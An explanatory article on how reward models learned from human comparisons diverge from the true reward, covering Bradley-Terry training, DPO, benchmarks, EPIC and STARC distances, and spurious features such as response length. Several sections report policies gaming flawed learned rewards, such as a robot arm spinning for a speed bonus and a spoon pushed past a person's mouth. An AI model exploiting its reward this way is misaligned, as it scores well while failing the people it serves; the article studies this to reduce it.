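# Why learned reward models differ from the true reward, and how data augmentation is used to narrow the gap

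## How a reward model is learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the policy, by trial and error. The policy might be a program that moves a robot's joints or a language model that writes answers. It acts, a function called the reward scores what it did, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward is easy to write down for a board game, where the winner is clear, but nobody knows how to write it down for most of what people want from a robot or a chatbot. Developers use a reward model instead. This is a function, usually a neural network, that learns from people's comparisons to score a response or a behaviour. For language models, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The learned score is a proxy for what people value and can differ from it. Adding artificial comparisons to the training data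 is one way to reduce the difference.

### Why people compare instead of writing a reward

Engineers sometimes write rewards by hand. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a simulated walking robot whose reward combines survival, forward movement and a penalty for control effort. They warn that a badly designed reward invites reward hacking, where the policy exploits flaws in the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the harder example of scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings. A rough attempt will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted.

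People can compare two behaviours more easily than they can demonstrate the task or score each behaviour. Few people can show a machine with many joints and a very non-human body how to move. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

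A learned reward model also reduces the human labour needed for training. A policy may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for people to watch in full. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment, and the learned reward model scored the rest.

### Preference pairs

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt, or two stretches of behaviour, and a label marking which is better. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), labellers picked the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, and the published dataset holds 64,832 such choices. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), labellers ranked between four and nine responses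 at once to collect comparisons faster, as a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

For a robot, the two options are short video clips. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to answer the average query. Contractors could prefer either clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. Such comparisons can teach behaviors for which no one had a reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which were made in less than an hour.

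A comparison label only ranks one answer above another. Lambert notes that the "chosen" answer may be wrong, as long as it is less wrong than the other one.

### From labels to scores

To get from labels to scores, researchers have to assume some rule that links the two. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

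P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Elo ratings in chess work similarly. The difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. For a robot clip, r(A) is the sum of the scores of all its moments, so the scores of many moments have to be learned from one label.

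Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 0.73. The reward model in effect predicts a 73% chance that a labeller will pick A.

Training then compares the prediction with what the labeller did, using the logistic loss:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the labeller picked A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the labeller picked B. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the difference in scores is one minus the model's probability for the actual label, which is 0.27 when the label agrees with the scores and 0.73 when it does not. Pairs that the reward model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore barely change it. A tie counts as half a vote for each side. Its loss is 0.81 with scores of 2 and 1, and reaches its minimum of 0.69 when the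 two scores are equal.

The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss as 2 and 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Scores for answers to different prompts therefore can't be compared directly. If a poem scores 2 and a piece of code scores 1, that doesn't mean the poem is better. The loss also doesn't set a zero point, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores until answers written by their labellers averaged 0.

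The loss also does not depend on why the labeller preferred A. The reward model can therefore lower the loss by rewarding any property that correlates with being preferred in the data, including spurious features, which do not make a response better.

### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy produces N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the highest-scoring one.

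Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so that it produces high-scoring responses in the first place. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the policy receives

R = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

for response y to prompt x, where π is the probability that the current policy gives to the response, π₀ is the probability that the starting policy gave to it, and β sets how much the penalty counts. Take β = 0.1 and a response with a score of 2 that the policy now produces 20 times as readily as before. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the response earns 2 − 0.3 = 1.7. Averaged over the responses that the policy actually produces, the logarithm in this formula is the KL divergence, the standard measure of how far a policy has moved.

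Best-of-N sampling does not change the policy, but it also has a KL divergence, because selecting the highest-scoring response changes the distribution of responses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate this divergence as log N − (N − 1)/N. It is about 1.8 for the best of 16 and about 10 for the best of 60,000, the largest N they tried.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. When responses are very different from those, the reward model's scores are extrapolations, and optimisation can lead to overoptimisation, where the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

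Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model. It trains the policy π on the preference pairs with the same logistic loss, using β log(π/π₀) as the implicit reward, where π₀ is the starting policy. This works because the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength β is π₀ with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled, where r is the reward. Solving for r gives β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. DPO still learns people's preferences only from the pairs, so removing the separate reward model doesn't correct for misleading pairs.

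### The true reward

Learning a reward model assumes that there is a true reward to match, a function that would score behaviour as the people concerned really value it. Rafailov and colleagues treat it as a function that generated the labels but that nobody can access. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, take human judgements as the ground truth and look for a function that matches them as closely as possible.

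There is probably no single true reward function, because people often disagree about which response is better. The labellers whom Ouyang and colleagues trained agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. The researchers in the summarisation project also agreed with each other 73% of the time, even though they had set the criteria themselves. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, reports agreement of roughly 60% to 74%, depending on the kind of task. Agreement also depends on the question asked. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, annotators agreed 70% of the time about which response was more helpful and 86% of the time about which was less harmful.

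Labellers may disagree because they make mistakes or because they want different things, and the agreement rate alone can't distinguish the two. Suppose all labellers share one true reward, and each independently makes a mistake on 16% of pairs. Two of them will then agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but on every pair 16% of people prefer the other answer. Two people drawn at random will again agree 73% of the time. In the first case, the labels are noisy readings of one true reward. In the second, there are several rewards, and a single score can at best be a compromise between them.

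The compromise also depends on whose preferences are collected. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their model learned the preferences of about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The contractors followed the researchers' instructions and worked on prompts from OpenAI's customers, whose intentions they had to guess. The researchers also changed the criteria, putting helpfulness first when collecting training data but asking labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

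Researchers can observe the true reward only in experiments where they supply it themselves. Christiano and colleagues used simulated robots and Atari games with built-in reward functions, hid the reward from the policy, and used it afterwards to grade the result. Their robot results suggest that not every difference between the learned and true rewards is a defect. With 1,400 labels generated from the built-in reward, policies trained on the learned reward scored slightly higher on the true reward than policies trained on the true reward directly. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward.

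Text has no built-in reward, so experiments on text use a large fixed model, called the gold reward model, in place of the true reward. Gao and colleagues had a gold model with 6 billion parameters label 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They could then get the "true" score of any response with almost no effort. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. But a gold model is itself a reward model with its own flaws, and Gao and colleagues' model always labelled the higher-scoring response as better, while no group of people would be so consistent. These experiments are therefore good evidence about how a gap opens up between two reward models, but weaker evidence about how large the gap is between a reward model and people.

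### Adding pairs that nobody labelled

Human labels take a lot of time and money to collect. The summarisation dataset took labellers thousands of hours, and doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs by only about 1.1%. Lambert puts one of the smaller commercial contracts for preference data at about $500,000. Data augmentation is appealing because developers add training pairs that they make from existing ones, or generate, instead of collecting new human judgements.

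Gao and colleagues found that training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score after optimisation, but training on four times as many fresh comparisons improved it substantially. To help, a pair added by augmentation must carry information that the original labels lack. Since no person has looked at the pair, that information must come from an assumption or from another model.

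Data augmentation may rest on the assumption that some change to a pair doesn't affect which item is preferred. A labeller's preference between two robot clips would presumably survive cutting the first few frames from both, and a preference between two answers might survive rewording both. The altered pair keeps the old label, and training on it pushes the reward model to ignore the change. Whether the model should ignore it depends on the prompt. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. Rewording the winning poem may remove the feature that made it win.

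Developers may also assume that two responses are equally good and add them as a tie. Christiano and colleagues found ties informative as long as they were not too common. Their simulated labeller returned a tie whenever two Atari clips had both earned no reward, so the clips were guaranteed to be equal under the game's built-in reward. In augmentation, the equality is a guess. If the guess is wrong, the loss pushes the reward model to give similar scores to responses that should be scored differently.

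The label can also come from another model. A developer can give a language model written criteria and ask it which response is better, or, as Yu and colleagues describe, have a model that handles both images and text compare what a robot did. In mathematics, a program can check the final answers and label a correct response as preferred and an incorrect one as rejected. A judging model can add knowledge missing from the original labels, but it can also introduce new mistakes. In *RMB*, AI judges matched human annotators on between 76% and 98% of comparisons, depending on the set-up, but the test used only cases on which all three annotators had agreed. It therefore doesn't show how well the judges do on pairs that people disagree about, where a second opinion would be most useful.

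## What counts as a gap, and how it is measured

Two reward functions can give very different scores and still lead to the same behaviour, so not every difference between the learned and the true reward is a problem. Some differences would remain however many comparisons people made, because several reward functions can fit the data equally well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) calls the reward function partially identifiable in this case. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the intended use.

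### Differences that may not matter

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A with a score of r = 2 and B with a score of r = 1. The starting policy produces each half the time, and the KL penalty has strength β = 0.5. The optimal policy weights each response by exp(r/β), which makes A e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as B, so A's probability rises from 50% to 88%.

| Scores of A and B | β | Predicted chance that a labeller prefers A | Chance that the optimal policy answers A |
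|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 88% |
| 102 and 101 | 0.5 | 73% | 88% |
| 4 and 2 | 0.5 | 88% | 98% |
| 4 and 2 | 1 | 88% | 88% |

Adding 100 to both scores changes neither the predicted preference nor the policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this holds for any added amount that depends only on the prompt. Doubling the scores changes the policy because the reward then counts twice as much relative to the penalty. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that rescaling the reward alters this balance unless β changes too, as in the last row. Without a penalty, doubling the scores would not change the best policy, which would always answer A. Best-of-N also picks the same response at either scale.

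Such shifts distort comparisons across prompts. *Poolwise* (2026) shows that they can make differences between prompts account for almost any share of the variation in scores. A developer who pools answers to many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones may therefore be selecting them more for their prompts than for their quality.

Comparisons can reveal the scale of the reward only because labellers make mistakes. In the table, doubling the scores raises the predicted agreement with A from 73% to 88%, and enough repeated labels would show which percentage is right. A labeller who always picked the higher-scoring response would reveal only the order of the responses. Skalse and colleagues find that noisy comparisons carry more information than perfect ones, but this holds only if the mistakes follow the assumed formula exactly and the data are unlimited.

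Knowing only how outcomes rank isn't enough to choose between actions with uncertain results. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10. A coin flip between the worst and the best is worth 5 on average, so it is better than a guaranteed middle outcome. If the values are 0, 9 and 10, the ranking is the same but the guaranteed outcome is better.

For robots, a further harmless difference is potential shaping. This gives each state s a number Φ(s) and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by

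γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A robot might get a bonus for entering the kitchen and pay it back on leaving. Over a long run the bonuses and charges cancel, apart from an amount set by the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. Comparisons between whole runs can't detect shaping that gives every starting state the same Φ. Comparisons between short fragments can, since a fragment may end just after the robot has collected the bonus.

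Even fragment comparisons don't determine the reward for transitions that can't happen in the training environment. This is harmless until the robot moves to an environment where they can happen. Their learned reward then depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

A difference between the learned and true rewards counts as a gap when it makes behaviour worse. Researchers usually express the harm as regret, which is the true reward the best policy would earn minus the true reward the chosen policy earns. They can test for a gap by checking the reward model on held-out pairs, by computing a distance between the two reward functions, or by optimising a policy against the learned reward and scoring it on the true one.

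### Ranking accuracy

Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs that the reward model orders the same way as the label. Random guessing scores 50%. Measuring it requires no policy training and no true reward function, but the result is limited by the quality of the labels. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, put the accuracy ceiling on older preference test sets at 60% to 70%, because annotators disagree.

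RewardBench tries to avoid this problem by using pairs where one response is better for a reason that someone can check. Its four main sections hold 2,985 pairs:

- **Chat** pairs a strong answer to an ordinary request with a weaker one.
- **Chat Hard** includes trick cases, such as a polished response that answers a slightly different prompt.
- **Safety** has refusals of dangerous requests, but also harmless requests with alarming words in them, which the model should answer.
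- **Reasoning** pairs correct code with buggy code, and correct mathematical solutions with wrong ones.

The best of more than 80 models in the original evaluation got 96.9% on Chat but 76.8% on Chat Hard.

A reward model can be highly accurate and still lead to terrible behaviour. Suppose it ranks 1,000 responses perfectly, except that it gives the worst one the highest score. It gets only 999 of the 499,500 possible pairs wrong, an accuracy of 99.8%, but best-of-N over all 1,000 would return the worst response. This happens because ranking accuracy weights all test pairs equally, while optimisation favours the responses with the highest scores. Researchers have also seen bad policies despite high accuracy in robot tasks.

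*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test more like best-of-N. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing gets 25%. Models score about 20 points lower than on the first version. The Ties subset has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The score there depends partly on whether the margin between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. This penalizes a reward model that strongly prefers "red" to "green", which ordinary accuracy wouldn't do.

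Scores on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly with results from best-of-N sampling, but Malik and colleagues warn that picking the top scorer doesn't ensure a good policy after reinforcement learning. Results could fall sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model families. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports experiments in which accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with how much the policy improved, while accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set predicted that improvement much better. Benchmark accuracy is probably most useful when the test responses resemble what the policy will write. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between benchmark accuracy and policy quality the "proxy gap".

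A reward model can also prefer a correct solution for reasons unrelated to its correctness. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every correct solution put its final answer in a LaTeX box and every incorrect one put it under an "# Answer" heading. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, and accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%.

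That swap is one of 28 transformations in reWordBench, which modifies RewardBench's pairs in ways that shouldn't change which response is better. Some transformations follow fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks around the text. Others imitate ordinary noise through paraphrases, typos, or translation into Spanish and back. A third group targets particular domains. For code, one transformation adds the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the buggy one. These comments don't affect what either program does.

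Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models and found large drops in accuracy across model types and sizes, in some cases to below 50%. Of the seven that output a score directly, the most accurate on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations. RewardBench may therefore rank models in the wrong order as well as overstate every model's accuracy. Some drops are less worrying than others, because a policy is unlikely to write "# bad" after each line of correct code, and the paraphrases and typos don't preserve meaning perfectly.

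Both benchmarks measure ranking accuracy. reWordBench covers more kinds of input without needing new labels, but only the changes its designers thought of. No fixed test set can be used to prove that a reward model has been repaired.

### Distance between reward functions

If the true reward is available, researchers can compare the learned reward with it directly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance for this called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which removes harmless shifts and rescalings before comparing the two rewards. Simply subtracting one set of scores from the other would count those differences as errors.

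The first step cancels potential shaping. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s, over randomly drawn actions and next states, and let M be the average of m over all states. For a move from s to s′ by action a, EPIC replaces the reward R with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

Any shaping term in R also appears in the averages with the opposite sign, so it drops out. The second step takes a sample of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so doubling a reward doesn't affect the distance.

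Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from optimising the learned reward is at most

16K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward, and K reflects how well the sample covers the transitions that the two optimal policies make. If either policy often makes moves that are rare in the sample, K is large and the guarantee is weak. If it makes moves that are missing from the sample, there is no guarantee.

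Their maze experiment shows why this matters. A point had to move around a wall to a goal, and a policy trained on the true reward earned −5.2. A reward learned from preferences had a distance of 0.07 from the true reward, and its policy earned −5.6. Two rewards learned from demonstrations had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their policies earned about −27 and −31. For these three rewards, the distance predicted the results well. The researchers then built a reward called Mirage, which matched the true one except that it gave a larger reward at a false goal behind the wall. Measured on transitions from an expert policy, which never went near the false goal, Mirage's distance was only 0.00005, yet a policy trained on it earned −30. Mixing in transitions from random actions raised the distance to 0.40.

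Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances with a stronger guarantee. STARC stands for Standardised Reward Comparison, and the computation has three steps:

1. Standardise each reward. One way is to fix any policy, such as acting at random, and let V(s) be the future reward it expects from state s. The new reward for action a in state s is the average of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s) over the next states that could follow. This removes potential shaping, and also removes any shifting of reward between the possible results of an action that leaves the average unchanged.
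2. Divide each standardised reward by its overall size, so that scale doesn't count.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Otherwise, let J be the expected true reward of a policy, and suppose the learned reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁. Then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (J_max − J_min) · d

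where d is the STARC distance, J_max and J_min are the true rewards of the best and worst possible policies, and U is a constant. Switching from π₁ to π₂ can therefore lose only a limited share of what was at stake. There is also a lower bound: for some pair of policies, the loss is at least another constant times the same product. A small STARC distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret.

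EPIC lacks both properties. Its bound on regret scales with the size of the reward, which can be very large even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same. It can also assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies the same way. On 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small simulated environments, the correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC.

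Unlike EPIC's distance, STARC distances depend on how the environment responds to actions, so a small distance in one environment guarantees nothing in another. They are also hard to estimate in large environments. When Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward for a simulated robot arm with a shaped copy of itself, the estimated distance was 0.90, though it should have been 0. The estimate for the reward with its sign flipped was 1.71, so the estimates still put the rewards in a sensible order.

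Neither distance changes when a reward is doubled, so neither reflects the effect of doubling on a KL-penalised policy, shown in the table above. Both also require the true reward or a trusted substitute, which mostly limits their use to experiments.

### The true reward of an optimised policy

The most direct way to measure the gap is to optimise a policy against the learned reward and see how much true reward it earns. This tests the responses or states that the policy actually produces, which a fixed test set may not contain. But it takes a lot of compute, and the result also depends on the training algorithm, so a bad policy may mean that the learned reward was wrong or that training failed.

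A good policy can also be misleading, because the learned reward behind it may still be wrong. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first but puts C above B. The policy goes to A, as it should, so its behavior doesn't reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the worst option.

The measured gap also depends on which policy researchers test. In robot control, the policy and the reward model often learn together: the policy acts, people or a simulated labeller compare clips of its behaviour, the reward model updates, and the policy trains on the new scores. Papers typically report how well this policy does. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) added a retraining test. They froze the finished reward model, trained a new policy on it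 from scratch, and graded both policies on the true reward, which had also generated the labels.

One test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The researchers varied the original policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps, always using 2,000 comparisons between 50-step clips. For each training length, they learned ten reward models and trained five new policies on each. Training the original policies for longer made them better but made the new policies worse.

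The clips used in the comparisons may explain this. With 8 million steps, the original policy was soon running well, so most clips showed good running. With 1 million, the clips ranged from bad running to good. The researchers suspect that the reward model learned little from the first set about how to get from flailing to running, which a new policy has to learn. If so, the learned reward was adequate for the policy trained alongside it but didn't describe the task.

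The reward model failed differently in a second environment, "Stay inside", a 20-by-20 grid split into two rooms by a wall with a narrow opening. The true reward is for staying in the inner room. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the comparisons contained little about the outer room, and the reward model sometimes gave cells there very high scores by accident. Some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned almost no reward. Averaging five reward models fixed this because the other models diluted one model's accidental high scores. All the new policies then did at least as well as the originals. Averaging had almost no effect on the original policies, so the usual evaluation would have shown neither the problem nor the improvement.

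Retraining doesn't always fail. In a smaller grid of 10 by 10 cells, new policies did slightly better than the originals, and training the originals for longer didn't make the new policies worse. The learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward still began to rise after 400,000 steps, but with no visible harm to performance in that environment. McKinney and colleagues also caution that all their tasks had simple true rewards, and that retraining failures in harder tasks may have other causes.

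## Features that predict preferences without causing them

Suppose labellers prefer correct answers, and correct answers in the data are usually longer. A reward model can then predict the labels well by rewarding correctness, length or a mixture of the two. Researchers call it causal confusion when a reward model relies on a feature that merely accompanies what people value. This can happen even if every label is right. Held-out pairs from the same source rarely reveal the problem, because correctness and length go together there too. The harm comes when a policy starts producing long, wrong responses.

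### High accuracy and failed policies in three robot tasks

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues studied the problem in simulated robot tasks whose true reward they knew. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

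For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward, then had it act at random on between 0% and 100% of its steps to produce runs that ranged from expert to useless. In the largest dataset, they paired each of 324 runs with every other and labelled the resulting 52,326 pairs using the true reward. They then trained a reward model on the labelled pairs and a policy on the reward model.

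| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The researchers also scored both policies with the learned reward, to rule out a failure of reinforcement learning. In Reacher, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 45.0 on average, while the much better policy trained on the true reward scored only 3.4. The pattern was the same in the other two tasks. Training had found behaviour that scored highly under the learned reward, so the fault was in that reward.

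In Feeding, almost all runs approached the mouth from the front. The true reward depends on the absolute distance between spoon and mouth, but the reward model learned to use the signed distance. If the mouth is at 0 and positions in front of it are negative, both rules give scores of −30 at −30 cm and −10 at −10 cm. At 20 cm past the mouth, the absolute rule gives −20 but the signed rule gives +20. The learned reward therefore favoured moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The distance to the mouth is a causal feature, so the reward model had the right input but learned the wrong function of it. Tien and colleagues use the term "reward misidentification" for any learned reward that does well on test pairs but produces a bad policy, which covers this case as well as spurious features.

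A small weight on a spurious feature can do little harm on the test set but still determine what the policy does after optimisation, if the policy can push that feature far beyond its usual range. In the Reacher training data, states with fast-moving joints had slightly higher true reward, and the learned reward included a small bonus for joint speed. The bonus did little harm on test pairs, where the arm rarely moved very fast. The optimised policy folded its arm and spun, which earns a far larger bonus than the movements in the test pairs.

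### Extra inputs, larger networks and more data

Eight of Reacher's 13 inputs, including the joint speeds, have no effect on its true reward. Tien and colleagues call such inputs distractors. Removing all of them improved the policy drastically, and performance fell almost linearly as more were left in. Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, where the main error involved a causal feature. It also requires knowing which inputs are irrelevant. That is feasible for a list of joint speeds, but a language reward model takes in the whole text, and nobody can remove the text's length or tone.

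Larger reward models did not reliably help either. Feeding, which had the largest dataset, was the only task where results improved steadily as the network grew. In one comparison, the extra capacity brought the learned reward closer to the true reward only on the training states, where the larger network had an EPIC distance of 0.210 and the smaller one 0.233. On the states that the policies visited during reinforcement learning, the larger network was further from the true reward (0.707 against 0.598) and did no better than an uncorrelated reward.

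More data helped in some tasks. Success in Feeding rose from 5.7% with 780 pairs to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with 52,326. In Reacher, success rose from 4% to 10%, but the average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. In HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, by contrast, the failures that remained with 7,140 pairs or more came mostly from reinforcement learning. The policy trained on the true reward scored about as high under the learned reward as the policy trained on the learned reward, or higher. The researchers attribute this to HalfCheetah's simple true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, and the reward model receives that speed directly as input.

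At the other extreme, the reward model for Itch Scratching failed even with more data, a larger network, no distractors and perfect labels. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The model received all the information needed to work this out, but it performed much better when given an extra input stating whether a scratch had just happened. A network can therefore fail to learn a causal feature even when its input contains everything needed to compute it.

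Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for moving away from the reward model's training data. Performance became even worse, because the policy exploited flaws in the penalty as well.

### When quality and an artefact always go together

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2025) argues that preference pairs may not show whether a feature matters. It separates the quality of a response, which depends on the prompt, from artefacts such as length or bold type, which can be seen without reading the prompt. If quality and an artefact are perfectly correlated, labels caused by quality alone look exactly like labels that the artefact helped to cause.

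Let S be the difference in quality between two responses and A the difference in some artefact, and suppose that A = 2S in every training pair. Three reward models could score the difference between the responses as follows:

| Score difference | Treatment of the artefact | Predicted chance of preferring a padded copy (S = 0, A = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| S | ignores it | 50% |
| A/2 | uses nothing else | 88% |
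| 2S − A/2 | penalises it | 12% |

All three expressions equal S on every training pair, so they have the same loss, and adding more pairs of the same kind can't separate them. They differ only on pairs such as the padded copy, where the artefact changes but quality does not. The network's architecture and training determine which expression it learns. To break the correlation, Liu and colleagues build pairs by matching responses with prompts from other examples.

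If the correlation ρ is below 1, the data contain exceptions, but learning from them may take many pairs. As a rough rule from linear regression, estimating the artefact's weight to a given precision takes 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many pairs as it would without the correlation. This is about 2.3 times as many for a correlation of 0.75 and 50 times for 0.99.

### When more data of the same kind helps

Liu and colleagues point out that if 80% of winning responses are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. Suppose the longer response won 80 of 100 pairs, and the reward model's only input is which response is longer. It gives the longer response a bonus of w, so it predicts a win for that response with probability σ(w). The total loss is

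−80 log σ(w) − 20 log σ(−w)

The loss is lowest where σ(w) = 0.8, which gives w = ln(80/20) = 1.39. The reward model is right 80% of the time but has no information about quality. With 100,000 such pairs, w would still be 1.39, and only its standard error would change, from 0.25 to 0.008.

The next example adds correctness as a second input. It uses 800 hypothetical pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response, in which labellers pick the correct one 90% of the time whatever its length.

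| | Pairs | Correct response wins | Longer response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response is longer | 700 | 630 | 630 |
| Correct response is shorter | 100 | 90 | 10 |

The longer response again wins 80% of the time (640 of 800), but the correct response wins 90% of the time in both rows, so length doesn't help predict the winner once correctness is known. The best fit gives a bonus of ln 9 = 2.20 for being correct and 0 for being longer. It can separate the two features because the shorter response is the correct one in 100 of the comparisons. More data of the same kind helps when it includes more of these exceptions and the reward model can use the feature that explains them.

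### Two routes to a spurious feature

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They prove that when DPO uses a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the best fit generally puts some weight on spurious features even with unlimited data. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, restate the two mechanisms. In the first, called mean difference, winners have more of the spurious feature than losers on average, so the feature predicts the winner directly. In the second, called leakage, pairs that differ in a causal feature tend to differ in the spurious one too, so the spurious feature gains some of the causal feature's predictive power.

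With one causal and one spurious feature, small score differences and β = 1, their solution for the weight on the spurious feature becomes

w_s = 2(v_c m_s − k m_c) / (v_c v_s − k²)

Here m_c and m_s are the average differences between winner and loser in the causal and spurious features, v_c and v_s are the averages of the squared differences, and k is the average of the product of the two differences. When all weights start at zero, the first training step changes each weight in proportion to its feature's mean difference, so m_s affects training from the start. In the 800 pairs above, m_c is 0.8 and m_s is 0.6, so the weight on length initially grows three quarters as fast as the weight on correctness.

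Balancing the data so that winners and losers are equally long on average would make m_s zero, but *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) notes that this leaves the leakage in place. The formula then gives length a negative weight if k and m_c are positive. If longer responses are more often correct but don't win more often, the best explanation is that length counts against them.

The claim about unlimited data needs a qualification. In the 800 pairs, v_c and v_s are 1 and k is 0.75, so the top of the fraction is 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. The two mechanisms cancel and length gets no weight. Moya and colleagues allow for exact cancellation in their proof but treat it as a coincidence that almost never happens. In these pairs, though, winners are longer only because correct responses tend to be longer and tend to win, which forces m_s to equal k m_c / v_c.

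The same result holds much more generally. With unlimited data, a reward model gives spurious features no weight if all of the following are true:

- The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and depend only on causal features.
- The reward model can use every one of those features in the right form.
- The features vary enough that none is an exact combination of the others.
- Training reaches the minimum of the loss, without a penalty or limit that changes where the minimum is.

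*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the same work, claims that spurious weight remains even with unlimited preference data that perfectly match the real quality of the responses. This is too strong as a general claim, because spurious weight remains only if at least one of the four conditions fails.

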